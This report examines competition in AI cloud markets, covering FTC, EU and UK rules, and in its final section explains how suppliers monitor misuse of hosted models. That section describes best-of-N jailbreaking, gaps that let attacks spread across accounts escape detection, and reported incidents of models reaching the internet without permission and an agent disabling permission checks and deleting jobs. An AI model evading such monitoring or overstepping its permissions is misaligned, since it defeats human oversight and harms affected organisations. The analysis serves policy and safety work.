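FTC staff showed that cloud providers can see some of their partners' customer numbers and revenue. For this to harm customers, the information would have to reach the people who build the provider's own models or set its prices, and they would have to use it against the partner, perhaps by launching a similar product first. Developers would also have to invest less or leave the market as a result. If the provider used the information only to cut its prices, customers would benefit at first.

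Providers have a legitimate use for much of this information, because they need to know future demand before they build data centres. They can also keep it from their own teams that compete with customers. When Nvidia bought the network equipment maker Mellanox in 2020, China's competition authority required Nvidia to protect other companies' confidential information and keep its chip and network teams separate. Jackson and Hogg report that the authority has since opened a case over possible breaches of its conditions, so such promises need checking.

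Information could also pass between competitors through a shared partner, such as Anthropic, which Amazon and Google both partly own. Jackson and Hogg warn that even a small shareholding can create opportunities for collusion if it gives the investor access to sensitive plans. But they consider collusion fairly unlikely in the most advanced AI technology, because it changes quickly and one company often has a large lead. The risk is higher with standardised products such as computer memory, whose makers ran an international price-fixing cartel from 1998 to 2002.

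Of the four theories, this one has the best evidence that providers can do what critics fear, but the evidence that they have done it, or that customers have been harmed, is much weaker.

### Tying software licences to a cloud

The maker of a widely used database may also run a cloud and let customers reuse their existing database licences only there. If a customer would have to spend $200,000 on new licences to use any other cloud, and the maker charges $1.1 million for computing while a rival charges $1 million, the customer would pay $1.1 million in total with the maker and $1.2 million with the rival. The rival would lose the sale even though its computing is cheaper.

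The theory assumes that customers cannot easily replace the database, that the extra charge does not reflect a real cost of supporting other clouds, and that the practice affects enough customers to weaken rival clouds. Microsoft's licences for Windows Server and its SQL Server database are the main example, and the CMA concluded in 2025 that they were harming competition.

One defence of such terms is that a company that has paid to develop software can usually decide what to charge for it, and that a lower price on its own cloud is a discount. Customers can also switch to free alternatives such as Linux. Microsoft's share of the cloud market fell from 20 to 19 percent in the year to autumn 2026, while Google's rose from 13 to 16 percent. Microsoft's licences have not stopped Google from growing, though Google might have grown faster without them.

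Much of that growth comes from AI, which mostly runs on Linux, so a developer choosing where to train a model can largely ignore Windows licences. The licences matter more to an insurer with hundreds of older Windows systems. If they keep those systems and their data on Azure, the insurer will probably use AI there too.

Discounts can have a similar effect. For example, a customer needs 100 chips at $100 each and has to buy at least 80 of them from the dominant maker. The maker offers 10 percent off everything if the customer buys all 100, which brings the bill to $9,000. Buying only 80 at full price would cost $8,000, so a rival could charge no more than $1,000 for the other 20, or $50 a chip, compared with the dominant maker's discounted price of $90.

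The European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over rebates that it said worked this way. The EU's highest court settled the dispute in Intel's favour in 2024, and Jackson and Hogg conclude from the case that authorities need thorough economic analysis to prove harm. Meyers and Bourreau think most cloud discounts are good for competition, but they would examine those that require very high minimum spending.

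### What the FTC's commissioners accepted and disputed

All five FTC commissioners voted to publish the staff's study of the AI partnerships, but the two Republicans objected to Section 5 of the study. In that section, staff suggested that the partnerships could affect access to computing and engineers, make it more expensive for developers to switch, and give cloud providers sensitive information that others lack.

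Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, praised the FTC staff report's insights from company documents but called its Section 5 speculation. Staff had finished within a year, covered only three partnerships, and acknowledged that they had not analysed the effect on competition. Ferguson advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he also thought AI might be the greatest challenge so far to the dominance of the largest technology companies, and he wanted the FTC to make sure those companies did not control AI innovators to weaken that threat.

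In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) wrote that the study "leaves no doubt" that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI products and markets. She shared Ferguson's objections and suggested that later work could examine whether contracts between these companies restrict free speech in consumer products.

The commissioners' criticism of the method is fair, because a contract can show that a developer promised to use one cloud but not what its models would have cost without that promise. The commissioners did not dispute the findings about what the contracts contain, and they took the possibility of harm seriously.

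### Whether the hyperscalers' influence has been positive

Meyers and Bourreau, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), concluded in June 2025 that the hyperscalers' influence on competition in AI had so far been positive on balance. They argue that market shares are of little use in judging an industry that changes this quickly. They looked instead for risky investment from many sources, frequent innovation, varied prices, and customers who are still working out what they need, and found all of these in AI.

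The growth of specialist clouds and the end of OpenAI's exclusivity have since supported their view. But some of their evidence is ambiguous. They treat below-cost prices as a sign that companies are competing to create a market, but a rich company trying to outlast poorer rivals would also sell below cost. And part of the investment in independent developers came from the hyperscalers.

Chip prices are also hard to interpret. Meyers and Bourreau report that Nvidia's H100 could cost $40,000, compared with $10,000 for the V100 two generations earlier. The H100 can do roughly eight times as many AI calculations a second, so the price per calculation fell by about half. Buyers gained, but more competition might have given them a larger share of the improvement.

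Jackson and Hogg are more worried. They accept that high concentration can be a reward for innovation, but warn that a company may turn to protecting its position once it has won. By November 2025, no authority in OECD countries had completed an enforcement case directly about AI infrastructure. This is only weak evidence that companies had behaved well, because competition cases take years and most of this industry was very new.

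### Evidence that would separate efficient scale from exclusion

Efficient scale and exclusion can both produce a few very large providers. Under efficient scale, a provider's cost per unit falls as it grows, customers get some of the saving, and smaller rivals lose business because their costs are higher. Under exclusion, rivals lose business even when their costs are just as low. Knowing how costs change with size would help distinguish the two. If a provider with 5 percent of the market can supply an hour of computing as cheaply as AWS can, lower costs do not explain why AWS has 26 percent.

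Much of the other evidence is in company records that only an authority or a court can demand.

| Practice | Evidence of efficient scale | Evidence of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating scarce chips | Similar orders wait equally long, whoever places them | Developers that compete with the provider wait longer or pay more |
| Presenting models | Customers who test several models prefer the provider's own | Sales follow the default and shift when it changes |
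| Handling partners' information | Only staff who plan capacity open the files | Model or pricing teams open them before a launch or price change |
| Licensing software | The extra charge on other clouds matches the cost of supporting them | The charge is higher, and rivals with equal costs lose customers |

The end of OpenAI's exclusivity also gives researchers something close to an experiment. They could compare businesses that kept their data on AWS with similar ones on Azure, before and after April 2026. If many of the AWS customers then adopted OpenAI's models for work they had been doing with worse ones, the exclusivity had been harming them.

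Microsoft could answer that it would not have financed OpenAI in 2019 without exclusive rights, and that customers might have had no such models to buy. Later evidence cannot settle what would have happened in 2019, but Anthropic's history suggests that exclusivity was not essential to financing later on. Amazon and Google both invested billions in Anthropic from 2023, and it sold Claude through both of their clouds. By then, however, ChatGPT had shown investors how much demand there was, which Microsoft could not have known in 2019.

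## Competition rules for cloud providers in the EU, UK and US

The final ruling in the EU's case over Intel's rebates came 15 years after the fine. The EU and the UK have passed laws that let authorities impose duties on the largest technology companies without first proving that they broke competition law. The United States has no federal law of this kind, so the FTC has to build a case against each company.

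An invented example shows what the rules change for a customer. A Dutch travel company runs an AI booking assistant on AWS and wants to move it to a cheaper French cloud provider. The company has fine-tuned a model on old customer emails, its agents are working on 900 unfinished bookings, and it has promised to spend a set amount with AWS.

### The Data Act's switching rules

The travel company already has some rights under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers cloud providers of every size. It can leave AWS on no more than two months' notice. AWS then has 30 days to complete the transfer, or up to seven months if it can justify why 30 days is not technically feasible. After that, the travel company has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data.

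From 12 January 2027, cloud providers may not charge customers for switching away. Until then, they may charge no more than the switch costs them. The ban covers egress fees and any fee for help with the move. Customers that use two clouds at once are not covered and may still have to pay the cost of transfers between them.

The Act also forbids providers from creating technical or contractual obstacles to switching, but the help they must give depends on the service. If a customer rents plain servers, the old provider has to take reasonable steps to help it get equivalent results elsewhere. For more elaborate services, which would include Bedrock, the provider only has to offer open interfaces and export the data in a common machine-readable format. A company that runs an open-weight model on rented chips therefore gets the most help, even though it could probably switch most easily without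 it.

AWS has published an online register of the data export formats for its more than 200 services, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Engineers can check it before they adopt a service, while it is still easy to choose a different one.

### Why the Commission designated AWS and Azure

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts further duties on gatekeepers, companies that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. Kirkwood (2026) sets out the usual test for a gatekeeper in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*. The company must have an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion. Its service must also have at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years.

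Amazon and Microsoft are large enough to be gatekeepers and already were for other services, but AWS and Azure did not meet the numerical thresholds. Kirkwood cites Bloomberg's explanation that cloud providers mostly sell through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. For example, millions of holidaymakers might use the Dutch company's assistant without opening an AWS account.

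The DMA lets the European Commission designate a company anyway, after an investigation that weighs evidence such as size, switching costs and ownership of related businesses. The Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure in November 2025 and designated both on 8 December 2026, making them the first cloud services to come under the DMA.

The European Commission designated AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act because they are the two largest cloud providers in the EU and have led the market for nearly two decades (*Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*). The Commission also said that many businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail need them to serve consumers, and that proprietary technical features make it difficult for those businesses to leave.

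The Commission added that large investments in AI reinforce this position. In June, the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) had gone further, calling the two companies' AI tools and partnerships "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". That announcement gave no figures, and a year earlier the CMA had found that AI played only a limited role in UK customers' choice of cloud. Demand for AI grew quickly in between, so the two findings could both be right. But the designation does not depend on AI being decisive, because the evidence about size and switching costs mostly concerns the older cloud business.

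Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply with the DMA. After that, the Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. Its first DMA fines, in April 2025, were far below that limit, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Only the Commission can enforce the DMA, although national authorities can help it investigate, as the Dutch competition authority did in this case (Kitson (2026), in *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA*).

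### What the designation changes for a customer

Article 6(9) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to let end users transfer their data for free, including through continuous, real-time access. Article 6(10) gives business users similar access to the data that they and their customers generate. The travel company could use such access to move gradually. It might send a tenth of its customers to the French provider in the first week while a live feed from AWS kept both copies of the booking records in sync. If something went wrong, it could send those customers back without losing a booking.

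Under Article 6(6), a gatekeeper may not restrict users from switching between the applications and services they reach through its platform. Kirkwood suggests the Commission could use this to unbundle a cloud provider's software. In AI, it might stop a provider from designing its agent platform to work only with its own models. This would help customers use a different model on the same cloud, but would do little to help them leave that cloud.

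Faisal (2026), in *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*, reports two other duties described by a Commission official. Gatekeepers may not use information from services hosted on their clouds to compete with the companies that run those services. For instance, a hyperscaler that builds its own models could not use a rival developer's confidential usage figures to decide what to launch next. Gatekeepers also may not impose disproportionate conditions, such as financial penalties, on customers who end their contracts.

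Few of the DMA's other articles suit cloud services, because the EU wrote the Act mainly for consumer platforms. Its explicit interoperability duties, for example, cover operating systems, virtual assistants and messaging apps. None of them clearly requires AWS to help the travel company translate its AWS permissions into the French provider's system, although such work is among the most expensive parts of a move.

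The Commission is examining this gap in a third investigation, which was still open on the day of the designations, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026). The DMA allows 18 months for such an inquiry, so a report should appear around May 2027. The Commission could then update the duties for cloud services. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, has said providers may face interoperability requirements.

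### The objections to the EU's decision

*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge its designation in the EU courts and that Microsoft has criticised the Commission for leaving out Google Cloud. An appeal does not pause the duties unless a court orders a suspension, so Amazon still has to prepare for June.

Amazon says the decision is wrong on the facts and the law. Andrew DeVore, one of its senior lawyers, wrote that it could discourage investment in infrastructure, slow European access to AI and raise costs. His warning is plausible for strict interoperability rules, since a provider has less reason to develop a new feature if it must immediately make it work with rivals' clouds. The warning is less convincing for the present duties, which mostly concern data and contract terms. If few customers leave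 even when they can take their data for free, those duties will cost Amazon little revenue.

Microsoft's complaint has some basis, since Google has been gaining market share while Microsoft has lost a little. A customer leaving Google Cloud has rights under the Data Act but not the additional ones under the DMA, such as free real-time access to its data. *OMI Applauds EU Decision To Appoint Amazon and Microsoft As Cloud Gatekeepers*, a statement from Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, also calls for an investigation of Google Cloud. But the DMA is meant for companies with a long-established position, and Google is still the smallest of the three. The case for including Google will get stronger if it keeps gaining share.

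### The UK's voluntary commitments

The CMA's 2025 investigation found that AWS and Microsoft each had up to 40 percent of UK spending on cloud services and that both had significant market power. It also found that egress fees, technical barriers and Microsoft's software licences limited customers' choice. It recommended that the CMA's board consider investigating both companies for "strategic market status", the UK's counterpart to gatekeeper status. The CMA can impose legally binding conduct requirements on a company with that status.

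On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board instead announced voluntary commitments from AWS and Microsoft on cloud services. It promised to review them after six months and kept the option of a formal investigation. The CMA said this approach would bring results sooner.

Microsoft and AWS agreed to waive egress fees for UK customers for at least 180 days while they switch, up from 60 days at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. Customers now qualify even if they decide to move only one service and leave the rest where they are. Companies that use two clouds pay less for transfers between them, and AWS promised a free tier on its new direct connections to Microsoft's and Google's data centres.

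Kirkwood (2026) reports in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* that The Balanced Economy, a non-profit, argued that commitments like these tend to be "overly general and difficult to enforce". She also describes wider concern that the CMA has softened since Doug Gurr, a former Amazon executive, became its chair. Gurr took no part in the cloud decision.

The criticism is only partly right about egress fees. Both companies agreed to write the waiver into their UK contracts, so a customer billed anyway could sue for breach of contract. However, the CMA could not fine the provider, and few customers would go to court over a fee of a few thousand pounds. Competition law would also not stop a provider from offering worse terms in later contracts, although that might lead the CMA to open a formal investigation.

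Some of the other promises are too vague to enforce. AWS said it would "continue to develop" a tool for managing several clouds and "continue to make improvements" to its documentation. It could keep both promises while changing very little for customers.

The companies' offers also support the critics. Waiving egress fees for departing customers costs a provider little because so few leave. Microsoft's licences probably matter more to its sales than these fees do, and the CMA saw no material progress on licensing.

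The CMA's review, published on 16 October 2026, concluded that the companies could do more to improve customers' choice. Its November call for evidence on access management and Kubernetes imposes no duties on them. For now, a UK customer moving its AI assistant avoids the egress fee but still has to pay its own engineers to rewrite the permissions.

### Microsoft's licences in the UK and the US

The CMA has moved towards binding rules for Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Office and the SQL Server database. It opened an investigation on 14 May 2026 and in October proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in this area. The consultation has closed, and the final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

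The CMA's 2025 investigation found that Microsoft charges AWS and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its software than it charges customers on Azure. If the CMA required Microsoft to charge the same on every cloud, an insurer whose database uses this software could run its AI on the cloud that suits it best without paying more for the database.

The investigation also covers AI assistants and agents inside office software. Some rivals told the CMA that Microsoft limits how well their products work with its own. A law firm might want an assistant such as Claude to draft in Word and search Outlook as smoothly as Microsoft's Copilot does. If Microsoft had to open these programs to rival assistants, the firm could switch assistants and keep the software its lawyers know.

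Designation alone would not bring any of this about, because the CMA would first have to consult on each conduct requirement. But the CMA could then enforce those requirements, which it cannot do with voluntary promises. In 2025, for example, Microsoft settled an EU case by agreeing to sell its Teams chat program separately from Office. Microsoft extended the offer to the UK, but only the European Commission can enforce the agreement.

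In the United States, the FTC began investigating Microsoft's licensing during the Biden administration. One question, according to Kirkwood, was whether tying office software to the cloud locks customers in. The FTC generally keeps investigations confidential unless it sues or settles, so it is unclear how far this one has got or whether it is still active. An investigation imposes no duties on Microsoft. To make Microsoft change its licences, the FTC would have to win a case or negotiate a settlement.

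American customers still benefit from some changes that European and British regulators prompted. For example, AWS lets customers anywhere in the world request credits for data transfers while they switch clouds. AWS can more easily withdraw these credits where no law requires them.

### Fine-tuned models, agent state and committed spend

The rules reduce some costs of moving an AI system much more than others.

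| Cost of moving | Data Act | Digital Markets Act, from June 2027 | UK commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egress fees on leaving | Banned from 12 January 2027 | Data transfers free of charge | Waived for at least 180 days |
| Transfers between two clouds in use | Charged at cost | Real-time access to data | Charged at cost, with some free connections |
| Rewriting permissions | Little help beyond open interfaces | No clear duty | CMA is gathering evidence |
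| Fine-tuned closed model | Training examples only, in most cases | Unclear | Nothing |
| Agent state | Stored records, but no right to resume a task | Live copy of the records, probably | Nothing specific |
| Unspent commitment | Termination penalties allowed | Disproportionate penalties banned | Nothing |

When the Dutch travel company leaves AWS, it can take the emails it used to fine-tune its model, but it is doubtful whether it can take the tuned model. The Data Act covers data a customer generates by using a service, but excludes anything protected by the provider's or another company's intellectual property rights or trade secrets. The tuned weights of a closed model would reveal much of the developer's original weights, so the developer could object to the release of the tuned weights.

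Some tuning methods avoid this by storing only the changes to the model in a small separate file called an adapter. The company might have a better claim to that file, but an adapter works only with the model it was made for. If the French provider didn't offer that model, the file would be useless there. A company that tunes an open-weight model is in a much stronger position, because the original model's weights are already public and any provider can run it.

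AWS would probably have to export the messages, files and logs, but a single export would soon be out of date because the 900 bookings are unfinished. If a customer cancelled a hotel an hour after the export, an agent on the new platform, working from the old record, might book the room again. Real-time access under the DMA would solve this by passing on the cancellation as it happened.

The new agent would also need a record of the old agent's pending tasks. The old agent might be waiting for an airline's reply, with permission to spend up to €600 on a replacement flight. The old platform may store this record in a format that no other platform can read, and the provider may call the format a trade secret. The Data Act's stronger duty to help customers get equivalent results applies only to plain infrastructure, so it wouldn't cover an agent platform.

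Common standards may eventually make switching providers easier. AWS and Microsoft have adopted the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to outside tools and data, and A2A, which lets agents made by different companies work together. The travel company could use these standards to connect its new agents to the airline and hotel systems more easily. But neither standard requires a provider to hand over a half-finished task in a form that another provider can resume, so the old agents may have to finish their bookings first.

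The EU Data Act largely does not cover committed spend, because its definition of switching charges excludes early termination penalties. Providers must tell customers about these penalties before they sign, but may still charge them. In the UK, the CMA found that discounts for committed spend did not harm competition, so it asked providers for no commitments on these discounts.

The DMA's ban on disproportionate termination conditions could therefore matter more to the travel company than free egress. Suppose the company commits to spending €5 million in return for a 10 percent discount but leaves after paying €3 million, and AWS demands the other €2 million. The services it used would have cost about €3.33 million without the discount, so it saved roughly €330,000. If the Commission decided that the proportionate penalty was to repay the discount, the company would owe about a sixth of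 what AWS demanded.

AWS could argue that it bought machines expecting the full €5 million, so its loss is greater than the discount. This argument is weak when chips are scarce and another customer is waiting for the same machines, but stronger if the machines would otherwise sit idle. AWS might also deny that the €2 million is a termination penalty, since a customer that stayed but spent too little would owe the same shortfall. Whether these arguments succeed could decide whether a customer like the publisher described earlier moves.

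## Monitoring misuse and correcting faults in privately hosted models

Many customers choose private hosting so that no outsider can read their prompts. But suppliers also read prompts to catch people who use AI models for fraud, hacking or weapons development. The case that private hosting weakens oversight has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Suppliers detect some misuse only from patterns across many prompts.
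2. Private hosting cuts suppliers off from those prompts, or lets them see fewer.
3. Customers do not replace the lost checks.
4. More misuse therefore goes unseen.

The argument holds only if its premises are true of the same customer, and often they aren't. A bank with a large security team may lose little when its supplier stops monitoring for misuse, but a small firm that resells a model to thousands of strangers may lose the only monitoring it had.

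### How a supplier catches misuse

Suppose a thief steals a retailer's API key, the secret code that gives software access to the retailer's account, and uses a model to break into a hospital. A supplier with full monitoring has five chances to stop the thief:

1. A real-time filter scores each prompt and answer, and can block a request immediately. The filter is usually a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" and "hacking".
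2. The supplier stores some or all of the text, typically for up to 30 days.
3. Offline classifiers search the stored text for patterns across requests, sessions and accounts.
4. An employee reads what the classifiers have flagged and judges whether it is misuse.
5. The supplier warns the retailer or suspends its account.

The real-time filter needs no stored text, so it can run under zero data retention. At launch, Claude Fable 5's filters could block questions about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 percent of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The next three steps depend on stored text, so zero data retention removes them.

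### Misuse that shows only across many prompts

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

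Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request. If a model's defences stop 99.5 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 percent.

A supplier can detect this attack without keeping any text by counting how often its filter blocks each account. AWS did roughly this on Bedrock in April 2026. Its classifiers scored prompts and answers, and AWS checked the scores for repeated violations without storing the text. Counting would not help with Houze's example, where the filter would probably score every request as harmless.

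Stolen accounts provide the best evidence from real attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, for about three weeks, which is long enough to do serious damage. Anthropic has also caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on that document. "Several" is vague, but Anthropic had little commercial reason to exaggerate the need for stored text, since it expected its retention rule to "pose real risks to our business success".

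Stored text also lets a company check for misuse after a filter fails. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it used another model to check them and flagged 1,197. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

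Thirty days may be too short for this purpose. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for security tests in which its models had reached the open internet without permission. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one incident took place in January 2026 and Anthropic did not discover it until August. If Anthropic had deleted its test records after a month, it would probably have missed the incident.

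### Which checks remain in each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who runs the real-time filter | Who stores text | Who can review it | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer, unless the customer has an exemption | Developer | Developer |
| Managed model service | Cloud provider | Cloud provider, for some models | Cloud provider | Cloud provider |
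| Developer-run platform bought through a cloud account | Developer | Developer, unless the customer has an exemption | Developer | Developer; cloud provider |
| Dedicated instance in the customer's cloud network | Customer, if it installs one | Customer, if it chooses | Customer | Cloud provider, usually without seeing prompts |
| Proprietary model on-premises | Customer or supplier, depending on the software | Customer, unless the contract says otherwise | Customer; supplier, if it has access | Supplier, if connected |
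| Self-hosted open-weight model | Customer, if it installs one | Customer, if it chooses | Customer | The landlord, if the machines are rented |

In the last three arrangements, private hosting largely cuts suppliers off from prompts. In a managed service, the developer loses access to them, but the cloud provider can take over the monitoring.

Some information still gets lost in that handover. An attacker could use Claude through AWS, Google and Anthropic at once, with a different stolen account on each. Each company would see only some of the requests. To connect the requests, the companies would have to share account details or the text of the requests, and customers choose managed services partly to prevent such sharing.

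### Amazon Bedrock's retention rules

AWS changed Bedrock's rules at least twice in 2026. In April it stored no prompts or answers and gave no staff access to them, although it could share anonymised classifier scores with developers. In June it introduced the rule under which Fable 5 customers' text went to Anthropic. It later replaced that rule with review by its own staff.

Customers now choose among three main settings. Under "none", AWS stores nothing. Under "default", the model's own terms apply, and AWS may store text to check for abuse. Under "aws_review", AWS staff may also read text if the model's developer requires human review. A fourth setting, "provider_data_share", remains from June but no longer sends anything to developers.

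A setting is an upper limit on what the customer permits. If a hospital chooses "aws_review", AWS still stores nothing from Opus 4.8, because that model does not require storage. The hospital could also choose "none" for its whole account and "aws_review" for one research project. Researchers on that project could then use Fable 5.2, but a doctor who tried to use it in another project would get an error message.

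The model determines how much AWS actually keeps:

| Model on Bedrock | What AWS stores | Who reviews it | Who can be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | All prompts and answers, for up to 30 days | Automated systems; AWS staff, for flagged text | Customers eligible for Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| OpenAI's closed models | Text flagged by a classifier, for up to 30 days | Automated systems | Eligible customers who ask AWS |
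| Claude Opus 4.8 | Nothing | Nobody | No exemption needed |

Images that appear to show child sexual abuse are an exception. AWS may store and review them for any model, and may report them to the authorities.

The rules also vary by date and region. In early November 2026, AWS told customers of its European Sovereign Cloud that staff might review Fable traffic flagged by a classifier, and that the exemption for Fable would last until 31 December. That documentation covered only Fable 5 and 5.1, as Fable 5.2 came out a few days later. By late November, AWS had added Fable 5.2 to its general documentation, where it says it may review text from such models "on any request". This is broader than reviewing flagged text, so a law firm should check the current wording for its region before making promises to clients.

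The two editions also differed on who grants exemptions. In October, AWS told European customers that Anthropic managed the exemptions. The general edition now refers customers to AWS and ties the exemption to Anthropic's programme.

If a customer lets Bedrock send requests to other regions, AWS stores the text in the region where the model ran, which may not be the region the customer chose.

When AWS suspects abuse, it emails the address registered to the account and asks for an explanation. It may suspend a customer that doesn't reply, so a company could lose access to its model because the address belongs to someone who has left.

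Fable's retention rule does not cover the models that criminals are known to have used most. Nearly all the cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the only exception was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. This is partly because the report covers activity from December 2025 and Fable came out in June. Anthropic also gives Fable stronger filters. Still, a customer can run Opus 4.8 on Bedrock with nothing stored, so if someone stole that customer's key and misused the model, AWS would have no text to examine.

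### Microsoft's modified abuse monitoring

Microsoft normally uses both automated and human checks to detect misuse of the OpenAI models it runs. As Microsoft described the process in 2025, classifiers score text by type and severity of harm, and other software looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to get round the filters. An AI model then reviews a sample of the suspicious text without storing it. If the model's confidence is too low, an authorised employee may read the text. Microsoft emails the customer about confirmed abuse and, except in severe or repeated cases, usually gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem before cutting off access.

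Customers with highly confidential data can apply for modified abuse monitoring. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing text for this purpose and stops human review, but automated checks may continue as each request arrives. Microsoft warned that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, but gave no figures. A reviewer might spot an attack that the software missed, or recognise that a toxicology laboratory has good reason to ask about poisons.

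According to Microsoft, customers must have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme to be exempt from human review, and some advanced models may have stricter criteria. The customers Microsoft monitors least are therefore among those it knows best. If automated checks find signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may limit a customer's access or ask it to accept human review again.

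These terms do not cover Claude in Microsoft Foundry, because Anthropic runs it. A company that has zero data retention for Claude there must open a separate Azure subscription to use Fable.

### Monitoring text that the developer cannot read

Developers offer similar exemptions on their own services. OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days by default but can exclude an approved customer's prompts and answers. In return, the customer must make sure its users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI can withdraw the exemption for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must tell the customer in writing first, and may then store and read text that its classifiers flag.

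Where a customer stores its data can affect this monitoring. OpenAI stores data outside the United States only for customers it has approved for special retention terms. A company that wants European storage for legal reasons may therefore also get less human review of its traffic.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both designed systems to detect patterns without the companies holding readable text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps its prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated software looks for patterns across them. If the software finds something, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI learns only the type of activity and its severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can share the text if it wants to appeal.

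Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement. The logs can stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software checks a rolling window of traffic. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, it has offered eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models for their internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time filters still apply to these customers and that Anthropic can withdraw the offer.

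Sending flags to the customer works well if a thief has stolen the customer's key, because the customer wants to stop the thief. The approach is poorly suited to misuse by the customer itself, which would be the first to learn that it had been detected. In its announcement, Anthropic does not say whether it would also receive a signal, as OpenAI does.

Comparing activity across customers is also harder. One of Anthropic's reasons for storing text was that attackers spread their work across accounts. If an attacker uses keys stolen from two companies in the same attack, each company's storage holds only part of the evidence. The detection software would have to combine findings from both, and neither developer explained in its announcement how it would do this.

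The new systems are partly a response to commercial pressure. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that Anthropic was backing away from its retention requirement because companies found it hard to use the models with sensitive information. The new systems may be a good compromise for a large bank, but they need a connection between the developer's software and the customer's logs, which an air-gapped site does not have.

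### Whether customers replace the lost checks

Customers can sometimes monitor their own use of a model better than a supplier can. If a company's staff send a million requests a day and a classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces 1,000 false alarms a day. For one of these, a supplier's reviewer might see an account number and some alarming questions about breaking into servers, while the company's own security team can look up the employee and find that she was hired to test the company's defences.

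A customer can also keep logs for years and link each request to a named person. It can run its own classifiers, including gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight OpenAI model that checks text against a written policy. Confidential computing gives the developer some assurance that its own filter stays in place. If the software approved to unlock the model's weights includes the filter, the customer cannot quietly remove the filter. But the filter checks each request separately unless the software also keeps a log.

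Supporters of private hosting also argue that a contract identifies the customer, which makes misuse easier to punish. This argument works well for a hospital with 500 employees, but it is weaker when a thief is using the hospital's access key, or when the customer is an application firm whose users sign up with only an email address.

Customers who can monitor a model may not do so. Even Anthropic has left gaps in monitoring its own staff. In one case described by rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. A manufacturer with two IT employees could easily miss such behaviour if a developer with specialist safety staff can.

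A company's interest in catching misuse depends largely on who is harmed. It has a strong interest in catching a thief who is reading its files, but less in catching a paying user who is writing scam messages to strangers, particularly if nobody outside could trace the messages to its model. The claim that customers do not replace lost checks is therefore most plausible for application firms with many unknown users, and least plausible for large regulated businesses using a model internally. No published survey shows how many customers in either group run their own checks.

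### No measured comparison of misuse rates

No one has published a comparison of misuse rates across hosting arrangements. Anthropic's September report describes notable cases but doesn't estimate how common misuse is on Bedrock or in private clouds. Comparing counts of detected cases would be misleading, because an arrangement with no monitoring would have none, however much misuse occurred.

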